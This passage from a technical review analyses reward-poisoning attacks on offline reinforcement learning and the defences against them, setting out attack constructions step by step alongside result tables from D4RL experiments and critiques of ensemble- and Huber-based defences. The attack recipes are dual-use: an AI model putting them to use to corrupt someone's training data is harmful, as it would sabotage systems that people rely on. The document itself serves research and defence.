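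$$J_{r}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_\mu}J_{r}(\pi)-\delta$$

for some small $\delta$.

This is roughly what researchers want from pessimism. Jiang and Xie describe it as the ability to compete with any policy that the data cover well, even when other policies are uncovered. But the guarantee applies to the recorded rewards, whether or not they are true, so an attacker can predict how the learner will respond to false ones. If the false rewards rank a bad policy above all the good ones by more than $\delta$, a learner that meets the guarantee can't return a good one. A less accurate learner, with a larger $\delta$, is harder to steer reliably.

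The assumption also means that the attacker gains nothing by promoting policies outside the data. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes a similar limit on backdoor attacks, which plant a trigger pattern in the training data that later sets off a chosen behaviour. It notes that conservative learners such as CQL easily penalise triggers far from the recorded data, which makes the attack ineffective.

### The condition for success

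Suppose the attacker wants the learned policy to be worth less than $V$ on the true reward $r$, and writes a false reward $\tilde r$ into the data. The attack is certain to work if there is a supported policy $\pi_1$ with $J_r(\pi_1)<V$ such that

$$J_{\tilde r}(\pi_1)\ >\ J_{\tilde r}(\pi_2)+\delta \qquad\text{for every supported } \pi_2 \text{ with } J_r(\pi_2)\ge V$$

Xu and colleagues prove this, and also prove that the same inequality with $-\delta$ in place of $+\delta$ is necessary. If the learner always finds the best supported policy, $\delta$ is zero and the two conditions are the same.

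For example, suppose the data support three policies, worth 80, 60 and 10 on the true reward, with $V=50$ and $\delta=5$. The attacker has to raise the value of the bad policy by more than 75 relative to the best one and by more than 55 relative to the middle one. Adding 40 to the bad policy and subtracting 36 from the best and 16 from the middle is enough, because the bad policy then appears to be worth 50 and the other two 44 each. If the attacker only lowers the value of the best policy, the learner moves to the one worth 60. The attacker therefore has to make the bad policy look better than every good policy, including any they haven't found.

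If the worst supported policy were worth 55, no false reward could meet the condition, so the dataset would be safe at the level $V=50$ whatever the budget.

When the attacker's budget limits the total of all changes, the easiest bad policy to promote is probably one that appears rarely in the data, but often enough for the learner to choose it despite the uncertainty penalty.

### How the attack builds the false reward

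The attacker doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities, so they can't calculate what each policy is worth. Xu and colleagues use offline learning itself to search for the policies. Their method, the policy contrast attack, has three stages:

1. Negate every reward and train an offline learner on the result. Under their assumption, this finds a policy within $\delta$ of the worst one that the data support.
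2. Train on the true rewards to find a good policy. Then give a low reward to every entry whose action is close to that policy's action, and train again to find a different good policy. In the main experiments they do this five times.
3. Go through the dataset and compare each recorded action with what these policies would do in the same state. If the action is close to a good policy's action, replace its reward with a low value. If it is close to the bad policy's action $\pi_1(s)$, set the reward to

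$$\tilde r = r+\Delta_1\left(1-\frac{\lVert a-\pi_1(s)\rVert}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance that counts as close. The bonus is largest for an exact match and falls to zero at distance $d$. If an action is close to both, it gets the bonus.

Xu and colleagues prove a limited guarantee about what the search for good policies can miss. If the last policy found is worth $V$, then any supported policy that differs from all the found ones by more than $d$ in every state is worth less than $V+\delta$. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that agrees with one of the found policies in even a single state. In practice, varying the number of good policies found from 3 to 15 made little difference to the attack.

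The attack lost some of its effect when Xu and colleagues only raised the false value of the bad policy or only lowered the false values of the good ones. They suggest that lowering alone can miss some good policies. Raising alone can fail because the false reward is complicated, so the learner may not find the bad policy even when it has the highest false value. A learner that met their assumption exactly would always find that policy, so falling short of the assumption protects the learner in this case.

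In the experiments the attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the victim's, so the attack doesn't rely on copying the victim.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on D4RL data with TD3+BC, IQL and CQL. They set the total budget to the amount needed to flip the signs of a random 30% of the rewards. Flipping a reward $r$ changes it by $2|r|$, so the budget is about 60% of the sum of all absolute rewards. No single change can exceed twice the largest absolute reward. Neither limit restricts how many rewards the attack can change, so it can spread smaller changes over more than 30% of the data.

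The table gives mean scores over five training runs. The last two columns give scores under attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning. These attacks build the false reward around random policies instead of supported ones.

| Dataset and learner | Clean | All negated | 30% flipped at random | Policy contrast | Random policy promoted | Random policy inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
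| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 13.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 16.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 1.1 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 43.9 |
| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 67.7 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 |
| Walker2D medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | −0.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 | 37.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 | 19.2 |

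On Walker2D medium-replay, random flips lowered IQL's score by 1.5 points, while the policy contrast attack lowered it by 48.3 with the same total budget. A test with only random flips would have made IQL look nearly immune.

The negated-rewards column is the most useful for judging a dataset. If the learner fits the assumption, negating every reward makes it return roughly the worst policy the data supports, so the score estimates how far any reward attack could push it. Negating every reward lowers CQL's score on Walker2D medium by only 14 points, from 82 to 67.7. For IQL on Walker2D medium-replay, the score with negated rewards is about zero.

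The medium Walker2D dataset was produced by one mediocre policy, while medium-replay contains the runs recorded while training that policy, including its early failures. According to Li and colleagues, runs average 840 steps out of a possible 1,000 in the medium dataset and 276 in medium-replay. Medium-replay therefore contains many more examples of falling over.

The learner also changes between those two rows, so the data may not explain the whole difference. CQL appears in two rows, losing 8.7 points on Walker2D medium and 54.9 on Hopper medium-replay, but the robot changes between them as well as the data.

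Randomly flipping the signs of 30% of the rewards should leave the order of policies unchanged on average, yet on Hopper medium-replay it cut CQL's score from 85.2 to 25.1, slightly below its score under the optimised attack. One possible reason is that the flips multiply the average rewards by 0.4 while CQL's conservative term stays the same size, so the term counts two and a half times as much relative to the rewards. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would mean that the flips hurt CQL by making it too cautious, without steering it towards any particular policy.

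### Where other attacks did better

On some datasets, other attacks did more damage than the policy contrast attack. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, promoting a random policy lowered IQL's score from 44.3 to 1.7, almost as low as negating every reward did, while the policy contrast attack only lowered it to 37.8. On Hopper medium-replay, inverting a random policy lowered CQL's score to 19.2, compared with 30.3 under the policy contrast attack, although the 19.2 varied a lot between runs.

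Xu and colleagues argue that their attack should be more efficient than these two because it concentrates on policies the learner might choose. The HalfCheetah result contradicts that argument. It also shows why a good score under one attack is weak evidence of safety, since IQL would have seemed fairly robust on this dataset if only the policy contrast attack had been tested.

The same caution applies to HalfCheetah medium-expert, where TD3+BC kept 76.2 of its 91 points. An attacker could add a constant to every reward in the mediocre half of the data, whose runs average 40.7, until those runs looked slightly better than the expert's, which average 88.1. This would take a little under 40% of the total reward in the dataset, well within the budget of about 60%. A learner that fits the assumption would then choose the mediocre policy. Xu and colleagues did not try this attack, and TD3+BC may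 not fit the assumption well enough for it to work.

When they negated every reward in this dataset, TD3+BC scored 13.1. That is far below the mediocre policy, which Li and colleagues' learners roughly matched. The gap may partly come from the different learners, but Li and colleagues also tuned theirs by true score, so their results may overstate how well a real victim would do.

Limiting the size of each edit did not help the victim either. Xu and colleagues reduced the largest allowed change from 2 times the largest absolute reward to 1.5 times and then 1 times, and the attack became slightly more effective. With smaller changes, the same total budget covers more entries and affects more policies. Lowering the total budget to the equivalent of 20% flips weakened the attack but did not stop it.

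Checking the rewards themselves might help more. The attack adds its bonus to the recorded reward, so with the largest budget an edited reward could reach three times the original maximum. Xu and colleagues limit the changes but not the resulting values, so a defender who rejected rewards outside the known range would force the attacker to use a weaker version than the one they tested.

They also ran TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC (a later refinement of TD3+BC) on one poisoned dataset, Hopper medium-expert. The attack harmed all four, but AWAC did much better than the others. AWAC trains its policy by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more valuable, so false rewards can change only the weights, not which actions are in the data. IQL trains its policy in a similar way, yet it lost 60% of its score on Walker2D medium-replay. Weighted imitation may help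 only when the data contain few bad actions.

### Narrow and diverse datasets

Whether learning from a dataset requires correct rewards is a separate question from whether false rewards can do harm. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown tested the first question with AWR, an older learner that also relies on weighted imitation. On Hopper expert data, AWR's return was 572 with the true rewards and 617 when every reward was replaced with the dataset's average. On the medium-sized Maze2D task, the same replacement cut its return from 134.6 to 30.5, below the 44.8 of a random policy. They show that AWR becomes behaviour cloning when every reward is zero, so it does well without rewards wherever plain imitation does well.

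By that test, the rewards in HalfCheetah medium-replay hardly matter. AWR's return was 4,138 with the true rewards and 3,935 when each was replaced by the average. But on the same dataset, IQL's score fell to about 1 when the rewards were negated, and to 1.7 when the attacker promoted a random policy. A constant reward favours no policy, so the learner falls back on typical recorded behaviour, which is decent in this dataset. But a false reward can steer the learner towards the worst behaviour in the data. The two studies used different learners, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that zero rewards are a poor test for poisoning.

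Training on negated rewards is a better test of whether the data contains a bad policy to steer towards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes negated rewards when it screens datasets for comparing reward-learning methods. A dataset fails this screening if agents trained on wrong rewards still perform well, which is reassuring for someone worried about poisoning.

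Li and colleagues' CQL results on HalfCheetah allow a cleaner comparison between datasets than the Walker2D rows. The learner and the robot stay the same, and HalfCheetah runs never end early, so there were no falls to remove.

| HalfCheetah dataset | What produced it | True reward | Negated reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One mediocre policy | 57.2 | 42.7 | 14.5 |
| Medium-replay | The training history of a mediocre policy | 48.2 | 32.4 | 15.8 |
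| Medium-expert | A mediocre policy and an expert | 75.2 | 42.4 | 32.8 |
| Random | A random policy | 30.7 | −5.4 | 36.1 |

On expert data for the HalfCheetah and Walker2D, all of their learners reached expert level even with wrong rewards.

The number of policies behind a dataset is therefore a poor predictor of the loss. The random dataset comes from a single policy, but its actions are varied enough that a learner can combine them into both better and worse behaviour. Medium-expert comes from only two policies, but one is about twice as good as the other. The loss seems to depend on the gap between the best and worst policies that the data support, and that gap also makes correct rewards valuable.

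A defender could narrow the gap by deleting bad runs before training, but needs to identify them by a criterion that the rewards don't affect, such as who collected the data. The attacker may have written the recorded returns, so a filter that ranks runs by return could throw away the good ones.

### Spending the budget where errors are large

Xu and colleagues choose which entries to edit by asking which policy each action belongs to. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the learner's errors instead. For each entry it calculates the temporal-difference error

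$$e = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the value that the entry implies and the value that the network currently predicts. Entries with larger errors have more influence on training. If $c_i$ is the size of the change to entry $i$, the attacker maximises $\sum_i |e_i|\,c_i$ while keeping $\sum_i c_i^2$ within a fixed budget. The solution is to make each change proportional to the error. With two entries whose errors are 3 and 1 and a budget of 10, changes of 3 and 1 give a total of 10, while two equal changes give 8.9.

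The paper describes tests of CQL, IQL, BCQ and BEAR on three D4RL robots, but gives results only for Walker2D. (BCQ and BEAR are learners that keep the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.) In the harshest of seven settings, the paper's proportional allocation cut CQL's return from 3,718 to 681. Random noise cut it only to 3,152, and changing each of the entries with the largest errors by the same amount cut it to 929. BCQ and BEAR also lost more than 80% of their returns, while IQL lost 33%. The paper reports that the proportional allocation lowered returns more than the equal one in every setting, but in its own results for the second-harshest setting, CQL's return fell to 859 under the equal allocation and 924 under the proportional one.

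These results provide little evidence about reward poisoning. The attack formula is written out only for the state, and none of the experiments edits rewards alone. The method pushes each entry in the direction that increases the network's error on it. Applied only to rewards, it would raise those that are higher than the network expects and lower those that are lower. This rule doesn't favour bad policies over good ones, so a reward-only version might be much weaker.

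An attacker who can edit states and actions can also change which policies the data support. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that finds short sequences of behaviour that are rare in the dataset and slightly alters their states and actions until they resemble common ones, leaving the rewards unchanged. When 1% of the data was altered by up to 5%, CQL's return on Walker2D fell from 3,132 to 438. Behaviour cloning, which never uses rewards, fell from 744 to 107. AWAC, the learner that best withstood false rewards, lost 85% of its return.

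Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to poor coverage over several steps. If a policy takes each recorded action at most twice as often as the data source does, it can follow a particular five-step sequence up to $2^5=32$ times as often. This is a worst case, but it shows that a sequence can be poorly covered even when each step looks well covered. Positive data bias protects a learner only while the attacker cannot access these fields.

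### When no reward can install the target

Even a supported policy can be out of the attacker's reach if the learner's model of the rewards is restricted. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues work out exactly when this happens for linear environments, in which each state and action has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ and the reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. An attacker who wants to install a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ looks for false weights $\theta^\dagger_h$ by solving

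$$\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{aligned}
&Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\epsilon\\
&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h\\
&\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert\le\sqrt d
\end{aligned}$$

for every step, every state that the target policy visits and every rival action $a$, where $d$ is the number of features. The first constraint makes the target action best by a margin $\epsilon$. The second keeps the rewards for target actions at their true values, and the third limits the size of the false weights. This is a convex program, so standard software can solve it.

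The result concerns online learners, which collect their own data over $T$ episodes. The attacker corrupts rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, and leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged. If the best margin is positive, a learner with good long-run performance departs from the target less and less often, so the total corruption grows more slowly than $T$. If the margin is zero or negative, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust. At least one standard learner with no defences then resists every attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than $T$.

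Features can rule out a target. Suppose, for example, that a learner chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose, and models the reward as a straight line in the dose. The medium dose's reward is then always halfway between the other two, so no false reward can make it better than both, and the best margin is zero.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah, which the attacker wants to make run backwards. They used a neural network to learn linear features for each task. These features differed between training runs, so the program classed the same task as attackable in some runs and robust in others. They collected 100 cases of each class per task and attacked each case for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner adopted the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases classed as attackable, and the attack failed in 88%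 to 93% of those classed as robust. Robustness is therefore a property of the learned features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not hold for the original task.

The analysis of how much editing the attack requires does not apply to a fixed dataset. An offline attacker edits the data once, and every edit counts towards the total, whether or not the learner ever takes the action whose reward was changed. The black-box version of the attack also needs new data, because it first steers the learner towards the target policy and then uses the resulting episodes to estimate how large the later edits must be.

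The restriction on what the learner can represent does carry over, at least for a learner that acts on its average estimates. If no weights make the target policy best, no edits to the dataset can make such a learner choose it. The model imposes no such restriction when every state-action pair has its own feature, which is consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that a successful attack always exists if the data contain every pair. The restriction also protects only against the chosen target policy. In the dosing example, an attacker who only wants to do harm can reverse the slope of the line and make the worst dose look best.

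Pessimism can remove this protection. Suppose the dataset has 100 entries for each dose, with average rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for low, medium and high. In a straight-line fit, the estimate for the medium dose is the most certain because it draws on data from both sides. A standard penalty for this model is 0.058 for the medium dose and 0.091 for the other two. The attacker lowers the high dose's average from 0.7 to 0.36, a total change of 34 across its 100 entries. The fitted estimates become 0.357, 0.387 and 0.417, so a learner without the penalty still picks the high dose. Subtracting the penalty gives 0.265, 0.329 and 0.325, so the pessimistic learner picks the medium dose. Without the penalty, no edit could have made the learner pick that dose.

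## Can uncertainty estimates recognise edited rewards?

A learner that could tell which recorded rewards are false could ignore them, even if the data cover some very bad policies. Several defences try to find the false rewards with uncertainty estimates, usually the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. They assume that the networks disagree more about edited entries than about unedited ones, and give the uncertain entries less weight in training. These methods do better than ordinary ensembles when the edited entries are chosen at random. But much of their success against reward edits seems to come from other parts of the algorithms, and an attacker can choose edits for which the networks' predictions will agree.

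### What disagreement measures

The networks in an ensemble usually train on the same dataset and differ only in their random starting weights. Training fits all of them to the recorded rewards, so their predictions end up similar wherever the data are plentiful, whether or not the rewards are true.

In a toy model, each network's estimate for an action is the average of the recorded rewards and the network's random initial guess, which counts as one extra entry. The action has nine entries, all with a reward of 0. Three networks with initial guesses of −1, 0 and 1 then estimate −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If an attacker changes all nine rewards to 1, the estimates become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Every estimate has risen by 0.9, but the gaps between them are the same. Disagreement in this model depends only on the number of entries, so it has the same weakness as a count-based penalty.

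Isolated edits can raise disagreement between networks if each one trains on its own random resample of the data. Suppose an action has 100 entries with a reward of 1, and the attacker changes one of them to 31. Some resamples miss the false reward and others contain it once or more, so the networks' averages are 1, 1.3, 1.6 and so on, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the attacker instead adds 0.3 to each of the 100 rewards, the total change is still 30, but every network's average is exactly 1.3, so they don't disagree.

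Neural networks trained on the same dataset may also disagree about an isolated false reward, because each may fit it to a different degree. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* found some evidence of this, as the gap between the ensemble's average estimate and a low quantile of its estimates was larger for attacked entries than for clean ones.

### Unseen actions and suspect entries

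Ordinary pessimism uses uncertainty to penalise actions that the policy might take but the dataset barely covers. The defences in this section also use it to reduce the influence of uncertain entries within the dataset. A learner can do either without the other. MSG, for example, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation when it chooses actions, but gives every recorded reward the same weight when it trains the networks. If a false reward has already shifted all the networks' estimates, subtracting the standard deviation afterwards does not undo the shift.

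Ye and colleagues developed the main theory of discounting recorded entries. In their one-step version, each recorded reward $y_i$ is the true expected reward for the state-action pair $z_i$, plus random noise, plus the attacker's change $\zeta_i$. The total corruption $\zeta$ is the sum of the sizes of these changes. The learner fits a function $f$ by weighted least squares:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{i}\frac{\big(f(z_i)-y_i\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

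$$\sigma_i^2=\max\left(1,\ \frac1\alpha\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{|f(z_i)-f'(z_i)|}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j \big(f(z_j)-f'(z_j)\big)^2/\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

The large fraction measures how far two candidate functions can differ at $z_i$ while staying close on the rest of the data. Its value is high when few other entries help determine the value at $z_i$. $\alpha$ controls how uncertain an entry has to be before it loses weight, and the constant $\lambda$ keeps the denominator above zero.

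Each weight depends on all the others, so the learner can't calculate them in one go. Ye and colleagues start with every $\sigma_i^2$ at 1 and recalculate them all repeatedly until none more than doubles in a round. For example, if an action has four entries and a feature of its own, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda$ ignored, its $\sigma^2$ goes from 1 to 5, then 11.2, then 16.7, where the procedure stops. Further rounds would take it towards 25, but Ye and colleagues prove that the approximate weights are good enough.

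### Influence, not honesty

The weights matter most when one unusual entry strongly influences the fit. Suppose a learner models the reward as $\theta$ times the dose, and the true $\theta$ is 0.5. The dataset has 100 patients with a dose of 0.1 and one with a dose of 1. In ordinary least squares, an entry's influence grows with the square of the dose, so the high-dose patient counts as much as the other 100 together. If the attacker changes that patient's reward from 0.5 to 1, the estimate of $\theta$ rises to 0.75. With $\alpha=0.1$, the procedure gives this entry a $\sigma^2$ of about 9.4, which lowers the estimate to 0.55.

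This is an improvement, but the method doesn't detect the edit, because it calculates the weights from the states and actions alone. The high-dose patient would get the same weight if the reward were unedited. The theory provides a limit on how much any poorly supported entry can move the estimates.

That limit is enough for a strong guarantee. In ordinary regression, the learner's margin of error grows with $\sqrt\zeta$. Weighting replaces this with $\alpha\zeta$, which stays constant if the learner sets $\alpha$ in inverse proportion to $\zeta$. Ye and colleagues combine the weights with pessimistic value iteration. For a linear problem with $d$ features and $n$ recorded episodes of $H$ steps, the loss is at most

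$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d\,\zeta}{n}\right)$$

on a scale where the largest possible return is 1. The first term is the usual loss without an attacker. The second is the cost of corruption, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on its order, even one that knows $\zeta$.

With ten features, a million episodes and a total corruption of 1,000, the second term is 0.01, ignoring constants. The corresponding term in the bound of Zhang and colleagues is $d\sqrt{\zeta/n}$, or 0.32. But if the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the episodes, $\zeta$ grows in proportion to $n$ and more data will not reduce the term.

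The guarantee requires knowing $\zeta$. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. In online learning, this choice keeps the loss at its usual order as long as the total corruption is at most about $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 in the example.

### UWMSG and the ensembles it improves on

For neural networks, Ye and colleagues replace the large fraction with the standard deviation of an ensemble of ten value networks. Their method, UWMSG, is MSG with weighted training. It divides each entry's squared error by $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is a constant $\mu$ times the standard deviation, kept between 1 and 10. With $\mu=0.5$, an entry keeps its full weight if the standard deviation is 2 or less. At a standard deviation of 6 its weight is one ninth, and no entry's weight falls below one hundredth. Unlike the weights in the theory, these weights can depend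 on the rewards, because the networks learn from the rewards.

Ye and colleagues tested two attacks that change the rewards of randomly chosen entries. The "adversarial" attack multiplies those rewards by −3, or by −5 for the hopper. The "random" attack replaces them with random numbers between −30 and 30. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs, in the simulator's own units.

| Dataset | Attack on rewards | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
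|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 20% multiplied by −3 | 1016.7 | 243.1 | −127.2 | −55.7 |
| | 20% random | 7299.9 | 4339.5 | 7128.2 | 7357.5 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 20% multiplied by −3 | 1433.4 | 605.8 | 61.0 | 9.5 |
| | 30% random | 2189.7 | 539.1 | −3.7 | −3.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 10% multiplied by −5 | 751.4 | 651.0 | 29.2 | 111.8 |
| | 20% random | 2021.1 | 1599.6 | 107.7 | 178.8 |

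UWMSG did best under all three adversarial attacks, though on the hopper it beat MSG by only 15%. EDAC and SAC-N learned almost nothing useful under these attacks. Yet on the halfcheetah, SAC-N had the highest return of the four when a fifth of the rewards were random. SAC-N can clearly learn this task from partly corrupted rewards, so it is unclear why it failed under the adversarial attack.

The average rewards probably explain this. Random rewards between −30 and 30 average zero, so replacing 20% of the rewards leaves 80% of the original differences between policies. Multiplying 20% of the rewards by −3 leaves only 20% of those differences ($0.8-0.6=0.2$). It also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 times the original reward, eight times the part that remains. UWMSG also does worse under this attack, with a halfcheetah return 86% lower than under random rewards.

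So the adversarial attack is a severe kind of noise. It keeps the average order of the policies, just as random sign flips do, and it doesn't promote any bad policy. UWMSG's results are good evidence that weighting helps an ensemble cope with very noisy rewards, but much weaker evidence that it helps against an attacker with a target.

Random rewards harmed EDAC and SAC-N more on walker2d and hopper than on halfcheetah, perhaps because the true rewards in the first two tasks are smaller. SAC-N's halfcheetah return averages about 7 per step, while UWMSG's hopper return under the same kind of attack averages about 2, so noise of up to 30 is much larger relative to the hopper rewards.

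Ye and colleagues report an average improvement of 104% over MSG across twelve tests, but half of these tests corrupt the next states, not the rewards. The improvement is 84% on the six tests that corrupt rewards, and 113% on the three of those that are adversarial. These averages use raw returns, so halfcheetah, which has the largest returns, counts the most. Ye and colleagues also tuned $\mu$ separately for each task and attack, which a victim without the true rewards couldn't do.

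### Robust IQL

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* found that IQL withstood most kinds of corruption better than the ensemble methods did, and introduced a more robust version, RIQL. RIQL rescales the states, trains its value networks with a robust loss, and uses a low quantile of a small ensemble as its value estimate.

The robust loss is the Huber loss. For an error of size $x$ it is

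$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta\\[4pt] |x|-\dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Squared error gives an outlier a very strong pull on the estimate. The Huber loss caps that pull, so the estimate stays closer to the median. Suppose ten similar entries have a true reward of 1, and an attacker multiplies three of them by −2. The average falls to 0.1, while the Huber estimate is 0.57 with $\delta=1$ and 0.96 with $\delta=0.1$.

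IQL trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. RIQL trains three or five and accounts for uncertainty by using a low quantile of their estimates, which can be less extreme than the minimum. If five networks estimate 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the 0.25 quantile is 4, while the minimum is 2. A low quantile lowers the estimated value of entries the networks disagree about. It also reduces their weight in the policy, because IQL and RIQL imitate each recorded action with a weight that rises exponentially with its estimated advantage. With the setting used in the experiments, lowering the advantage by 0.5 cuts an entry's weight by 78%.

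The adversarial reward attack in these tests flips the signs of a random 30% of the rewards, which shrinks the average differences between policies to 40% of their original size. The random attack replaces 30% of the rewards with numbers between −30 and 30. Tests of both attacks use the medium-replay datasets. The table gives normalised scores averaged over four training runs, and the scores in the last two columns are also averaged over the three tasks.

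| Learner | Halfcheetah, flipped | Walker2d, flipped | Hopper, flipped | Average, flipped | Average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| MSG | 47.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 20.3 |
| UWMSG | 43.8 | 52.9 | 23.6 | 40.1 | 55.6 |
| CQL | −1.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 38.3 | 57.6 |
| Decision transformer | 37.0 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 56.8 | 60.9 |
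| IQL | 42.6 | 73.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| RIQL | 44.1 | 85.0 | 65.8 | 65.0 | 70.5 |

UWMSG again improves on MSG, mostly on the walker2d and under random rewards. But IQL and the decision transformer, which estimates no uncertainty, both beat UWMSG on average under both attacks. MSG has the best halfcheetah score in the table and the worst walker2d score, while CQL collapses on the halfcheetah and does well on the walker2d. The learners' ranking varies so much between tasks that conclusions drawn from a single task could be misleading.

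The ensembles also do poorly outside the medium-replay data. On the medium-expert datasets with random rewards, EDAC averages 29.2 and MSG 10.7, both far below behaviour cloning at 70.1. CQL and IQL average about 94, and RIQL averages 99.1.

RIQL's advantage grows when the attack is stronger. Multiplying 30% of the rewards by −2 shrinks the average reward difference between policies to a tenth of its original size. On walker2d, IQL's score then falls to 22.9 while RIQL's stays at 81.1. On hopper, IQL and RIQL both do badly, scoring 24.7 and 35.5 respectively.

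Tests that remove one part of RIQL at a time suggest that the Huber loss does more against false rewards and false next states, while the uncertainty-based quantile does more against false states and actions. Uncertainty still has some use here, since IQL did worse in most settings with one value network than with the lower estimate from two. But RIQL's results on rewards are better evidence for robust regression than for detecting edits through disagreement between networks.

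### Why recorded actions help

In IQL and RIQL, false rewards can change only the weights given to recorded actions. MSG, EDAC and SAC-N instead search over all actions for the one with the highest cautious value estimate. If the estimates are badly wrong, these methods tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* tested this with a variant that learns values exactly as IQL does but trains the policy to maximise them. With a tenth of each of the four fields corrupted, the variant scored close to zero, well below behaviour cloning. Versions that kept IQL's imitation-based policy training but changed how values are learned did much better. The comparison is clean, but it mixes reward edits with other kinds of corruption.

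Repeated value updates may add to the problem. In some tests, Ye and colleagues found that EDAC and SAC-N improved early in training and then got much worse. They suggest that corruption builds up as each estimate feeds into others. Stopping early might help, but a victim who can't measure true performance wouldn't know when to stop.

Imitation protects less when the recorded behaviour is a poor guide. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal in a maze. Behaviour cloning scores zero there under every kind of corruption. With 20% of the rewards corrupted at random, IQL averages 5.6 over four tasks and RIQL averages 33.0. On the two medium-maze tasks, IQL scores above 60 when actions are corrupted instead, so it can solve them despite corrupted actions but not despite corrupted rewards. IQL's apparent resistance on the walking robots may therefore come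 partly from data on which imitation already works fairly well.

There is also a theorem for IQL, which bounds the loss from corruption by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

plus the errors of the imitation itself. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $M$ measures coverage, $N$ is the number of entries and $\zeta$ is a measure of total corruption. With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99 and the best possible coverage, the bound is below the largest possible return only if $\zeta/N$ is under 0.000025. The proof also assumes that the learner already has the correct optimal value function. The argument for this assumption treats corruption as noise that averages to zero, and rewards chosen to favour a policy don't average to zero.

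### Entropy as a warning sign

TRACER, the method in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*, is the most direct attempt to separate edited entries from clean ones. It learns a probability distribution for each action value, using the recorded states, actions and rewards as evidence. It measures the distribution's spread by its entropy, then divides part of each entry's training loss by the exponential of that entropy. For a uniform distribution, the exponential equals the width, so doubling the width halves the weight on that part of the loss.

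To test this, the paper labelled the corrupted entries, hid the labels from the learner, and drew 500 batches, each with 32 corrupted and 32 clean entries, at regular points in training. It counted how often the corrupted half had the higher average entropy. The count fluctuated but rose over training, and corrupted entries tended to have higher entropy even when the learner did not use entropy as a weight.

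But averaging over 32 entries makes a weak signal look strong. Suppose entropy follows a bell curve in both groups, and corrupted entries average 0.3 standard deviations higher. The corrupted half would then have the higher average in about 88% of batches, but a single corrupted entry would have higher entropy than a single clean one only 58% of the time. The test also corrupted all four fields at once, so it doesn't show how well entropy can identify entries where only the reward is false.

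TRACER's largest gains are in that combined setting, where it averages 24.5 against RIQL's 20.3. When only the rewards are corrupted, their average scores are nearly equal. Both score 65.0 with flipped signs, and with random rewards TRACER scores 70.4 and RIQL 70.5. Like RIQL, TRACER uses the Huber loss and weighted imitation. Adding Bayesian inference and entropy weights to these brought no average gain on the reward tests.

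### Changing the optimiser or the exploration

Two papers from 2025 leave the suspect entries as they are and change other parts of training. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) suggests that corruption pushes training towards solutions where a small change in the network's weights causes a large rise in error. Its optimiser first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the error fastest, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours solutions whose error stays low when the weights change slightly.

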